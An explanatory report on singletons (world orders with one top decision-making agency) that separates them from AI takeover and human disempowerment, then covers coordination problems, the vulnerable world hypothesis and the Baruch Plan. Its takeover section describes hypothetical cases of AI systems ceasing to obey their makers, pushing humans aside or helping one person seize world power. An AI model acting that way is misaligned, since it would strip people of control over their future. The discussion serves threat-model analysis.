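# Singletons without an AI takeover, from world government to rule by aligned AI

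## What a singleton is, and why it need not be an AI that seized power

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he wrote that such an agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

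Bostrom's concept of a singleton includes an AI that has seized control of the world, which is what writers on artificial intelligence sometimes mean by the word, but it also includes many other arrangements, some with no AI. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which parties acting separately produce a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. The usual example is an arms race. Some of these problems bear on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, which is why some people want a singleton. Others fear one because nobody outside it would remain to correct it if it turned out badly.

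### What can count as a singleton

The most familiar candidate is a world government, a political authority with jurisdiction over all of humanity. Bostrom lists a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship as possible singletons. Either would need the power to prevent threats to its supremacy as well as legal jurisdiction. If one member state kept an arsenal large enough to ignore the world parliament, the world government would not be a singleton.

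Bostrom also lists a friendly superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. It would form a singleton if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Bostrom imagines one that enforces certain background conditions, such as security, and otherwise stays out of daily life, so people living under it might hardly notice it. A later term for something close to this is "AI guardian", an AI with enough power to enforce a limited set of rules on everyone, such as keeping the peace, while people decide the rest. Bostrom also mentions a human mind that someone has copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world, a case that is hard to classify as either human rule or machine rule.

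Two further examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values, and Bostrom treats those values, together with everybody who holds them, as an "agency" in a broad sense. The other is a self-enforcing moral code that requires followers to favour one another. Once enough people have adopted it and can monitor and enforce compliance, holdouts do better by joining, so the code can spread to everyone. To count as a singleton, it would still have to prescribe enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, which a universal rule against theft presumably would not do.

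These leaderless cases use the word "agency" very loosely. A helpful reading, from the entry on singletons at the EA Forum (a discussion site of the effective altruism movement), is that humanity has to behave roughly like a coherent agent. Even so, it is not obvious how a world united only by shared values would prevent threats to itself. Somebody would have to stop any dissenting group that appeared, and Bostrom does not explain who. The moral code deals with dissenters better, because its followers already have a reason to treat outsiders worse.

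A singleton can also contain many independent agents with their own goals. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, where companies, churches and parties compete and disagree, but none can overthrow the legal order by winning. The inhabitants, or representatives they elect, could decide what the singleton does. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would share the faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and micromanagement. However, the definition doesn't guarantee a tolerable life. *Singleton*, a reference entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, includes the possibility that a singleton destroys civilisation on coming to power.

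Whether an agency stands at the highest level depends on who else is within reach. On Bostrom's account, many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach. Such a colony would make its own final decisions, and the Earth government would have no assured way to stop it from becoming a threat. So a world government could stop being a singleton without losing any authority on Earth if a settlement on Mars became independent.

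### Advantage, singleton, takeover, disempowerment

Discussions of singletons often use three other terms. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology or other power large enough to allow complete world domination. An AI takeover happens when AI systems seize control of the world against the will of the people they were supposed to serve. Human disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's collective ability to steer its own future.

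A singleton is easy to confuse with an AI takeover. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), for instance, uses "singleton scenario" to mean a future in which an AI keeps improving itself until it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a definition that excludes a world republic.

One imagined case is enough to pull the four apart. Suppose that a group of governments jointly builds the first AGI, meaning AI that matches humans across almost all intellectual work. The AGI speeds up research so much that the project soon has a superintelligence while nobody else is close. The project now holds a decisive strategic advantage, and the story can continue in several ways:

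- The governments publish the technology and rivals catch up. There was an advantage, but no singleton ever formed.
- The governments keep the technology to themselves, use it to prevent any challenge, and go on giving the AI its orders. The world has a singleton and has had no AI takeover.
- The AI stops obeying, and so do the AIs that other countries have meanwhile built. Together they push people aside, and none of them is strong enough to rule the rest. That is an AI takeover without a singleton.
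- Every AI goes on obeying its owner, but over several decades people hand so much of the economy and the state to these systems that they can no longer take it back. Humanity is powerless, and no AI ever seized anything.

The second continuation is close to a scenario in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note on how the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. The note assumes that developers can make aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the goals or follows the instructions its makers intended. A project with a large enough lead might then be able to disarm all other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. It could also decide whether to give power back. None of this requires the AI to disobey its developers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which cites Bostrom's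 definition, includes an extreme version in which millions of superintelligent systems help a single person seize power.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 may be an example of an advantage that its holder did not turn into a singleton. According to *Superintelligent takeover*, a Dialogue Review article that draws on a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the United States could have threatened or attacked the Soviet Union before Moscow had a bomb, a course that the mathematician John von Neumann favoured and the philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported. It could also have used the monopoly to create a world government with itself at the centre. It did neither. The article explains that states dislike risking what they already have, that they have to worry about factions on their own side, and that a first strike would have killed an enormous number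 of people. A superintelligent AI might face few of these restraints, so it could be much readier to use such an advantage.

The American lead, however, was probably never decisive. A commenter on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on the same chapter, objected that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had a good air force and had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. This objection seems strong for the first year or so, when the United States had only a few bombs. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* similarly cautions that dominating the world may require much more than being able to destroy it.

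The distinction between a takeover and a singleton has better support. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that discussions of existential risk from AI sometimes assume a unipolar outcome, in which one agency holds the decisive power. The outcome could just as well be multipolar, with several misaligned AI systems of comparable strength competing and cooperating. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, which are powerless next to humans even though no single human or human institution rules the world. People could become similarly powerless next to AI systems, and it would make little difference to them whether one system or a thousand held power.

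Disempowerment is harder to separate from takeover, partly because some authors define takeover in terms of disempowerment. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales uses "takeover" for AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment, so every takeover in this sense disempowers people. On the looser definition above, a takeover might cause no lasting disempowerment, because people might regain control after ten years.

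Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) examine the reverse case, disempowerment with no takeover, at length in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests in large part because they need human labour and thought. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and represented. If competition leads firms and governments to replace people with AI, that reason weakens, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits can neglect its population without losing revenue. This could happen without a coordinated grab for power and during rapid growth, with people still rich in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks. Making each AI obey its designers would not be enough to prevent it.

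This is an argument about incentives rather than an observed result, but it shows that the two ideas are distinct. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by defining control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose that ability through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Writers do not all use "takeover" in the same way, however. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) uses "gradual takeover" for a scenario in which companies, governments and individuals voluntarily hand functions over to many AIs until the AIs make all the decisions. In this report's terms, that is disempowerment without a takeover, if it lasts.

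Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it. Humanity could survive and prosper in that condition. Delegation alone does not cause it, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A singleton under human direction may or may not permanently disempower humanity in this sense. A dictator whom nobody could ever remove would do so even if no AI had rebelled. Whether a benevolent ruling AI would do the same is disputed.

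### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's paper also presents the singleton hypothesis, the prediction that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls this an open question but thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not. It covers every form a singleton can take, so someone can accept it without expecting rule by AI.

The main reason to expect a singleton is historical. Humans once lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then formed chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and, more recently, regional alliances and international bodies. If this trend toward larger units continues far enough, it ends in a single one. Bostrom adds that surveillance, reliable lie detection, better communications and AI could make a singleton easier to establish, while the spread of cryptography could hinder the kinds that rely on strong central control. A catastrophe might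 speed up the process, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

The trend is only suggestive evidence. It has sometimes reversed, as when the collapse of the European empires and of the Soviet Union left the world with more independent states than before. The last step also differs from the earlier ones, because the need to resist rivals helped hold chiefdoms and nations together, and a singleton would have no rivals. The word "eventually" makes the hypothesis very hard to refute. Bostrom allows that if the costs and risks of a singleton exceed its benefits, enlightened resistance might make one less likely to form.

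### Four questions about any singleton

Since the label covers both a republic and a tyrant, it settles very little about what living under a singleton would be like. Four questions bring out the differences:

1. Who makes the final decision?
2. Over what matters?
3. By what means does the singleton enforce its decisions?
4. Who can change the arrangement or end it?

The work on control gives some reason to choose these questions. Chin and colleagues stress that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so people might lose control of small matters and keep control of large ones, or the reverse. They also count the ability to reset goals as part of being in control, which bears on the last question. So does Bostrom's remark that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable if its surveillance and security technology could prevent every internal challenge. That would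 be a case of lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes practically impossible to change.

In a democratic world republic, voters and their representatives decide whatever matters the constitution assigns to the world level. Courts and police enforce the decisions, and the voters can amend the constitution. The self-enforcing moral code is a harder case, since nobody in particular decides and its followers enforce it by favouring one another. Changing it could be very difficult even if most people had come to dislike it, because whoever departed from it first would lose everyone else's favour.

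## How a singleton could reduce existential risk

The argument that a singleton would make humanity safer has three premises: some existential catastrophes would come from coordination problems, independent powers cannot reliably solve those problems, and a singleton can. If all three hold, a singleton would remove or shrink one source of existential risk. Total risk might not fall, however, because a singleton could bring risks of its own, such as permanent tyranny.

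### Four problems for independent powers

Bostrom gives four examples of coordination problems that may be unsolvable as long as the world has many independent agencies at the top level. The most familiar is an arms race, which is expensive even if it never leads to war and could cause extinction if it does.

Another is a race to colonise space. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which colonists who do not coordinate use up shared resources. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), describes how such a race might change the colonists. Settlers who spend resources only on reproducing and claiming more space gradually outcompete those who also spend them on other things. Eventually, agents whose main goal is to reproduce might dominate the universe, even though hardly anyone wanted this at the start.

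The same process could happen on Earth, and harmful evolutionary competition is another of Bostrom's examples. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition drives in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming may be a precedent. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds compete for work and lose the capacity for conscious experience because it gives them no economic advantage. A singleton could prevent this by changing which traits competition rewards.

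Bostrom's remaining example is a single state, group or person that gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. This is a slightly odd argument for singletons, since the winner might well form one. Bostrom's point is that a singleton that existed before the breakthrough could have shared the benefits more fairly. So the example favours an early, fair singleton over a late, selfish one more than it favours singletons over a world of many powers.

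The four examples don't support the first premise equally well. A war with sufficiently destructive weapons is an existential risk on any definition. The space race and the evolutionary future could leave a large population alive, so they count as existential catastrophes only if the resulting world is drastically worse than what humanity could have had. Assadi thinks this is plausible but leaves open how good or bad such a future would be.

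### An arms race in a two-by-two table

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to arm or show restraint. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second is B's, and higher is better.

| | B shows restraint | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B holds back, state A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by holding back. A does better by arming in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both arm and get 1 each when they could have had 3. This outcome, known as the prisoner's dilemma, doesn't require either state to be stupid or malicious, and a promise from B to hold back would not change A's best choice.

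Now add an authority that imposes a penalty worth 2 points on any state that arms.

| | B shows restraint | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A arms** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Restraint is now better for A whatever B does (3 against 2, or 0 against −1), and likewise for B. Both states hold back, and the authority never has to punish anyone. With these payoffs, any certain penalty above 1 point is enough. If inspectors would catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 2 points, because a state that cheats would expect to be punished only half the time.

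The penalty must also work against the strongest state. An authority that the strongest state can defy cannot change that state's payoffs, which is why the third premise is about a singleton rather than just any international body. The singleton must also be willing to enforce the rule, as assumed in the table.

### Whether independent powers could manage alone

Not every arms race has the payoffs in the first table. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a working paper on coordination failures, notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis also analysed rivalry between states as a "stag hunt", in which a state prefers restraint if it expects the same of the others. If the 4s in the first table were 2s, the game would be a stag hunt. Mutual restraint would then be stable without an enforcer, since neither state would gain by being the only one to arm. Mutual arming would also be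 stable, but the states would need only enough assurance of each other's restraint to reach the better outcome.

Repetition can also help. If the states play the game with the original payoffs every year, each can threaten to arm forever once the other cheats. Cheating then brings 4 instead of 3 this year, but 1 instead of 3 in every later year. If a state values each year's payoff at a fraction *d* of the previous year's, continued restraint is worth 3/(1 − *d*) and cheating is worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is worth more whenever *d* is above one third, so only a very impatient state would cheat. Dasdan proves an exact condition for when an arrangement of this general kind sustains cooperation. But the threat works only if states can detect violations and have later rounds in which to retaliate. A successful disarming strike or a decisive lead in superintelligence might end the game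 in one move.

A model of the AI race suggests that even this case is not hopeless. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues let two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. The result depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how uncertain the technology is, and how costly the states think a loss of control would be. There are four kinds of outcome:

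- Both states pause out of self-interest, because they regard a loss of control as bad enough to outweigh winning.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more. This happens most easily when they are nearly level.
- Either both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other.
- The leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake.

The first outcome needs no enforcer, and the third may need only inspection and diplomacy, so a singleton would make the largest difference in the other two. Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a pause currently looks limited, but argue that it is growing as more people come to see uncontrolled AI as a serious danger. Their model has only two players, which makes coordination easier than among ten.

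Governments have a mixed record of reducing global risks without a world government to compel them. They phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer through the Montreal Protocol. But the Cold War powers achieved only limited disarmament in several decades of trying, although they all accepted that nuclear war was a serious danger. Bostrom estimates that the world spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear arms in that period. Dasdan rates transformative AI as harder to govern than climate change or nuclear weapons, using an index that depends on Dasdan's own scoring of each case.

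Recent assessments of international institutions are mostly pessimistic. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026), a paper on the search for alien technology, describes the United Nations as largely powerless in global crises because its members cannot agree. The Global Challenges Foundation, in *Ecological collapse*, describes the system that grew out of the Second World War as fraying. These brief assessments don't measure how often coordination fails. But the second premise doesn't require it to fail every time, since even coordination that usually succeeds would be inadequate if a single failure could be fatal.

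### The arithmetic of many actors

A simple formula shows how quickly small chances add up. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, supposes that *E* independent actors can each end civilisation and that each has the same probability *P* of doing so in any year. The chance that civilisation survives for *y* years is then

(1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*).

If ten independent powers each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for a century is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 63%. With only one such power, the chance of avoiding it is 0.999^100, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 10%. The time until a catastrophe becomes as likely as not rises from about 70 years to about 690.

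These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real yearly risk. They also apply only if the single power is no more dangerous than each of the ten was. If it is ten times as reckless, with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of catastrophe over the century is again about 63%. The total risk depends roughly on the number of actors multiplied by the risk from each. Having no rival to race against might make a single power more careful, but having no rival to fear and no outside critics might make it less careful.

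The formula also assumes that *P* covers accidents as well as deliberate acts, that neither *P* nor the number of actors changes over time, and that the actors are independent. States are not independent, because they provoke and deter one another. Merging them would therefore change each one's risk as well as their number.

The number of actors can also be hard to determine. Sotos counts about two for nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. But Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that during the coup attempt of August 1991, the coup's leaders held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. A world government with ten generals who could each launch the arsenal might count as ten actors.

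Having more actors can be dangerous even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of altruists, any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody. If each acts on a private judgement, the step will happen too often, because one overly optimistic member is enough. Suppose that a risky experiment is a bad idea and that each of ten laboratories has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40%. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, objects that the result assumes agents who are not fully rational. A rational laboratory would ask why nobody else had run the experiment, and laboratories that talked to one another could pool their evidence. The objection weakens this argument for a singleton, because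 sharing information might remove much of the problem.

Sotos is concerned with individuals. Sotos searched a database of medical literature for work on genetic techniques and found about 180,000 authors with at least five publications over eight years, a rough proxy for the number of people who could exploit a civilisation-ending technique if somebody discovered one. If each of them had a yearly chance of about one in 26 million of ending civilisation, there would be an even chance of it ending within a century. Replacing ten governments with one would not change the number of biologists, so to reduce this risk a singleton would have to watch or restrain people as well as unite states.

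### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom develops this distinction between states and individuals in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls humanity has drawn so far are white (beneficial), and some are grey (harmful or mixed). It has not yet drawn a black ball, which is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

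Nuclear weapons might have been much easier to make. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce, but Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were enough. A government that learned of this in the 1930s could have tried to suppress the physics, but researchers elsewhere would have rediscovered it. Nobody could have removed all the glass and metal from the world, and many cities would eventually have been destroyed.

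The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to carry out acts that almost everyone opposes.
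2. The world has limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This is much less severe than an existential catastrophe. The hypothesis could be true even if none of its black balls threatened extinction, so an argument about existential risk needs a stronger version, which Bostrom mentions but does not pursue.

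There are four types of vulnerability, and they call for different remedies.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What could stabilise the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people who want it can bring it about | "Easy nukes" | Preventive policing, plus global governance if some states refuse to police |
| 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to use devastating capabilities | "Safe first strike", in which whoever attacks first escapes retaliation | Global governance |
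| 2b | A great many actors profit from slightly harmful acts that add up to devastation | "Worse global warming", with perhaps 15 or 20 degrees of heating | Global governance, and in some cases stronger policing |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and well-coordinated people would still use it | "Surprising strangelets", a physics experiment that destroys the planet | Neither remedy directly, though more caution could help |

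Global governance matters most for Type 2a, which is a higher-stakes version of the arms race in the payoff table. Bostrom calls the solution trivial once effective global governance exists, since the governing institution could order every state to dismantle the weapons and send inspectors to make sure nobody rebuilds them. It might also keep its own arsenal in case somebody did.

Preventive policing would have to be extremely thorough to stop a Type 1 catastrophe, since missing a single person might be fatal. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers respond to suspicious activity. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. A singleton would not automatically protect against this type of catastrophe, because a world government might have the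 only army on Earth but police no better than today's. Perfect policing inside every state would also not stop states from attacking each other.

Bostrom considers two other remedies, restricting technology and changing people's motives, and finds both too weak to be general solutions. Stopping all technological development would be close to impossible, and permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones would help, though mostly by buying time. Changing motives would do little about Type 1 unless it reached nearly everyone. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives might cut Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because with some technologies one such person would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

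Building the institutions only after a black ball appears might also fail. International agreements can take decades and a surveillance system would take years to build, while a recipe for mass destruction could spread online within days. This is probably the best reason to want some governance capacity in advance, although building it early means accepting its drawbacks before anyone knows whether the danger is real.

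It is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, it gives only one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and Bostrom deliberately says almost nothing about the reasons against them. The two remedies could also conflict. States with better control over their own populations might be more capable of fighting each other, and leaders with powerful surveillance might take more foolish technological risks.

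The hypothesis also doesn't strictly call for a singleton. The governance Bostrom has in mind must be able to prevent great-power war, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction and manage the worst global commons problems. It could leave everything else to states, including taxation and the division of territory, which Bostrom mentions in his definition of a singleton. It could consist of one dominant superpower, which would probably be a singleton, or of strong multilateral institutions, which might not be.

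### Jebari and Adler's six risks

Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, argue more directly that political unity would reduce extinction risk. They define a "world system of governance" as global institutions that make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with an authority that their members accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. Such a system could be a world state or a closely integrated union of states, so not every version is a singleton. They draw on theories of international relations to argue that such a system will probably emerge.

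Such a system would reduce risk in three ways. It would make war between great powers less likely, and Jebari and Adler think only wars of that size could cause extinction. It would reduce security competition, which creates danger even in peacetime. The Soviet Union, for example, built a programme able to produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and accidentally released anthrax spores in 1979. Finally, it would improve cooperation by building trust, preventing states from free-riding, and freeing some of the money the world spends on its militaries, which was $2.4 trillion in 2023.

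Jebari and Adler apply these mechanisms to six risks, as follows.

| Risk | How division adds to it | What a world system would improve |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war and nuclear winter | Great-power war, arms races | War risk, security competition |
| Severe global warming | Free-riding, distrust, lack of resources | Joint action, trust, military spending |
| AI | Arms races, too little global regulation | Security competition, joint action, trust |
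| Bioweapons | Use in war, arms races, too little regulation | War risk, security competition, joint action, trust |
| Asteroids and supervolcanoes | Weak joint response, distrust that makes countermeasures risky | Joint action, trust |
| Pandemics | Local conflicts, disinformation, vaccine hoarding | Security competition, joint action, trust |

Although rivalry between states doesn't send asteroids towards Earth, the table includes them because political unity might allow people to safely build a system for deflecting them. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued that without global institutions to foster trust, such a system would increase extinction risk.

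The table doesn't estimate the size of the reductions, which Jebari and Adler say is difficult to predict. The size matters a great deal for their purpose because they want to defend the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which extinction risk is unusually high now and will fall permanently to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If the risk stayed at that level every century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Halving the risk in every century would raise the chance to about 42%, and cutting it to a tenth would raise it to about 85%.

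The philosopher David Thorstad had already doubted that unity would help enough. He argued that the United States contains about 4% of humanity, so a world government that cared about everyone would have only about twenty times as much incentive to prevent extinction. Jebari and Adler reply that the benefit would come from changing how states interact, not from making a government care more. This seems right, since State A in the payoff table arms because arming is its best response, and caring more about its own citizens would not change that. But their reply leaves open whether the reduction in risk would be large and permanent enough to end the time of perils.

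### Dangers that unity would leave in place

Conflict between states could turn into conflict inside the world government. Provinces, parties or branches of the armed forces might fight for control of it, and the winner would gain far more than the winner of an ordinary civil war. A singleton can by definition prevent internal threats to its supremacy, so the question is whether any real institution could meet that definition for long. The claim that small conflicts can't cause extinction gives little comfort here, because a civil war over a world government might involve the weapons of every former great power. Bostrom also warns that trying to create a singleton by force could be dangerous while others can still resist.

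Accidents and technical failures could happen under a single authority too. Type 0 vulnerabilities are by definition not coordination failures. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. A world government's scientists could make a similar mistake with worse consequences.

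Misaligned AI is partly a technical failure, so a single world project with no rivals could still build a superintelligence, wrongly believe it to be aligned, and lose control of it. But a singleton could give safety research more time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, argues that some safety problems may take years or decades to solve, that noticing them requires moving slowly, and that a race makes it very hard to halt for long enough. A singleton could pause AI development for twenty years without worrying that somebody else would finish first, though it might not choose to, and the research might still fail.

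### Other ways to stop harmful competition

Even where competition is the whole problem, a singleton may not be the only solution. Assadi identifies three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, and a strong defensive advantage.

In multilateral coordination, the parties monitor and restrain one another. Assadi's small-scale example comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves. The campaign against ozone-destroying chemicals is an example among states.

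New technology might extend such arrangements to harder cases. States could place large deposits in escrow and forfeit them if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines that enforce the treaty. But technology might also help cheaters. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write nuclear warhead-checking software that looked honest but secretly approved fakes. The winning program accepted an object with very little fissile material as a weapon.

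If defence has a strong advantage over attack, groups don't have to coordinate, because each can ignore its competitors without losing its independence. Before ships could reach them, hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life while farmers displaced hunter-gatherers on the continents. Defences in space might someday be similarly strong. Such defences would protect a group from conquest and competition, but much less from harms that cross borders without an invader, such as greenhouse gases.

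Assadi assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions are absent. The probability of an evolutionary future is therefore at least the probability that all three are absent. That is the probability of no world government, times the probability of no strong coordination given no world government, times the probability of no strong defensive advantage given neither of the others.

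Assadi gives no numbers, but invented ones can show what the formula implies about singletons. Suppose that any one of the conditions would be enough to remove the risk. Suppose also that, without a world government, there is a 70% chance that strong coordination fails to appear and, if it fails, a 70% chance that no strong defensive advantage appears either. The risk is then 49%, and creating a world government would remove all of it. If coordination had only a 20% chance of failing to appear, the risk would be 14%, and a world government could remove no more than that. Assadi suggests that promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising than promoting a world government, partly because of the danger of global tyranny.

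## The Baruch Plan: a world authority over atomic energy

In June 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world. Once the authority's controls were working, the United States would give up its atomic bombs, which no other country yet had. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes this as a rare moment when influential people in a state with a monopoly on a new weapon seriously considered surrendering it.

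The plan began in December 1945, when Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy and the American government had to decide what to propose there. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, passed the question to five consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency, chaired the group, which also included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three industrial executives. After about seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

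### From inspection to ownership

The consultants concluded unanimously that a ban on bombs would fail if it relied on states' promises and on inspectors to check them. The work that leads to nuclear power is nearly the same as the work that leads to a bomb, so for most of that work an inspector would have to judge a government's intentions. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. Inspectors would have to be good scientists to spot new techniques, but good scientists would not want a career in policing. Inspection would also leave states afraid of each other, and a state that doubted its neighbour's promise would have a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own.

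The consultants' solution was to change who could do the work at all. An Atomic Development Authority would have the exclusive right to mine uranium and thorium, run the plants that turn them into bomb material, and do research on atomic explosives. States and companies could do everything else under licence, including running research reactors and eventually some power stations. For these the Authority would lease out "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed could not easily serve for weapons. (Zaidi and Dafoe point out that denaturing of this kind is not technically possible, so part of the plan rested on a mistake.)

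This made violations much easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anybody else's uranium mine breaks the rules, whatever its owner says it is for. The argument depended on uranium being a bottleneck, since every practical route to a bomb needed it. If the Authority suspected a hidden plant, it might ask a body like the International Court to request access.

The Authority would have no significant army. Barnard and colleagues accepted that it could not defend a plant against the country where it stood, and thought that a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. They relied on what they called a "strategic balance", with plants and stockpiles spread across many countries. If a government seized the ones on its own soil, the others would be alerted and could take over the ones on theirs, so countries would start from roughly equal positions if the system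 collapsed.

### What Baruch added

President Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch kept the Authority but made changes to the report that Zaidi and Dafoe call more hawkish and more favourable to business. He allowed for private companies to mine and refine uranium, and he put far more emphasis on punishment. The original report had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate penalties, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the episode.

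In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch asked for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. The violations included possessing a bomb, separating bomb material, seizing the Authority's property and interfering with its work. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five great powers could veto a punishment, and Baruch wanted to remove the veto "only as it affects this particular problem". He argued that there would be no time for debate because a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

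The plan would have worked roughly as follows:

1. The nations adopt a charter that sets out the Authority's powers and the stages by which it acquires them.
2. The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and brings them under its control.
3. It takes over existing plants for making bomb material, builds others around the world, and licenses safer work.
4. When the controls and penalties are in effective operation, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has, and gives the Authority its remaining knowledge.

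Baruch left the exact timetable to negotiation, as the consultants had. They had also reassured American readers that if the arrangement broke down halfway, the United States would still have its plants and be in a favourable position.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a proposal that reversed the order. It would "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons" and require existing stocks to be destroyed, according to an American diplomatic telegram by Smith (1946).

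| | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|
| When the United States gives up its bombs | After controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who runs dangerous plants | The Authority | States |
| Who punishes violators | The nations acting together | Each state, under its own laws |
| Whether the veto applies | Not to punishment for atomic violations | To all atomic matters |

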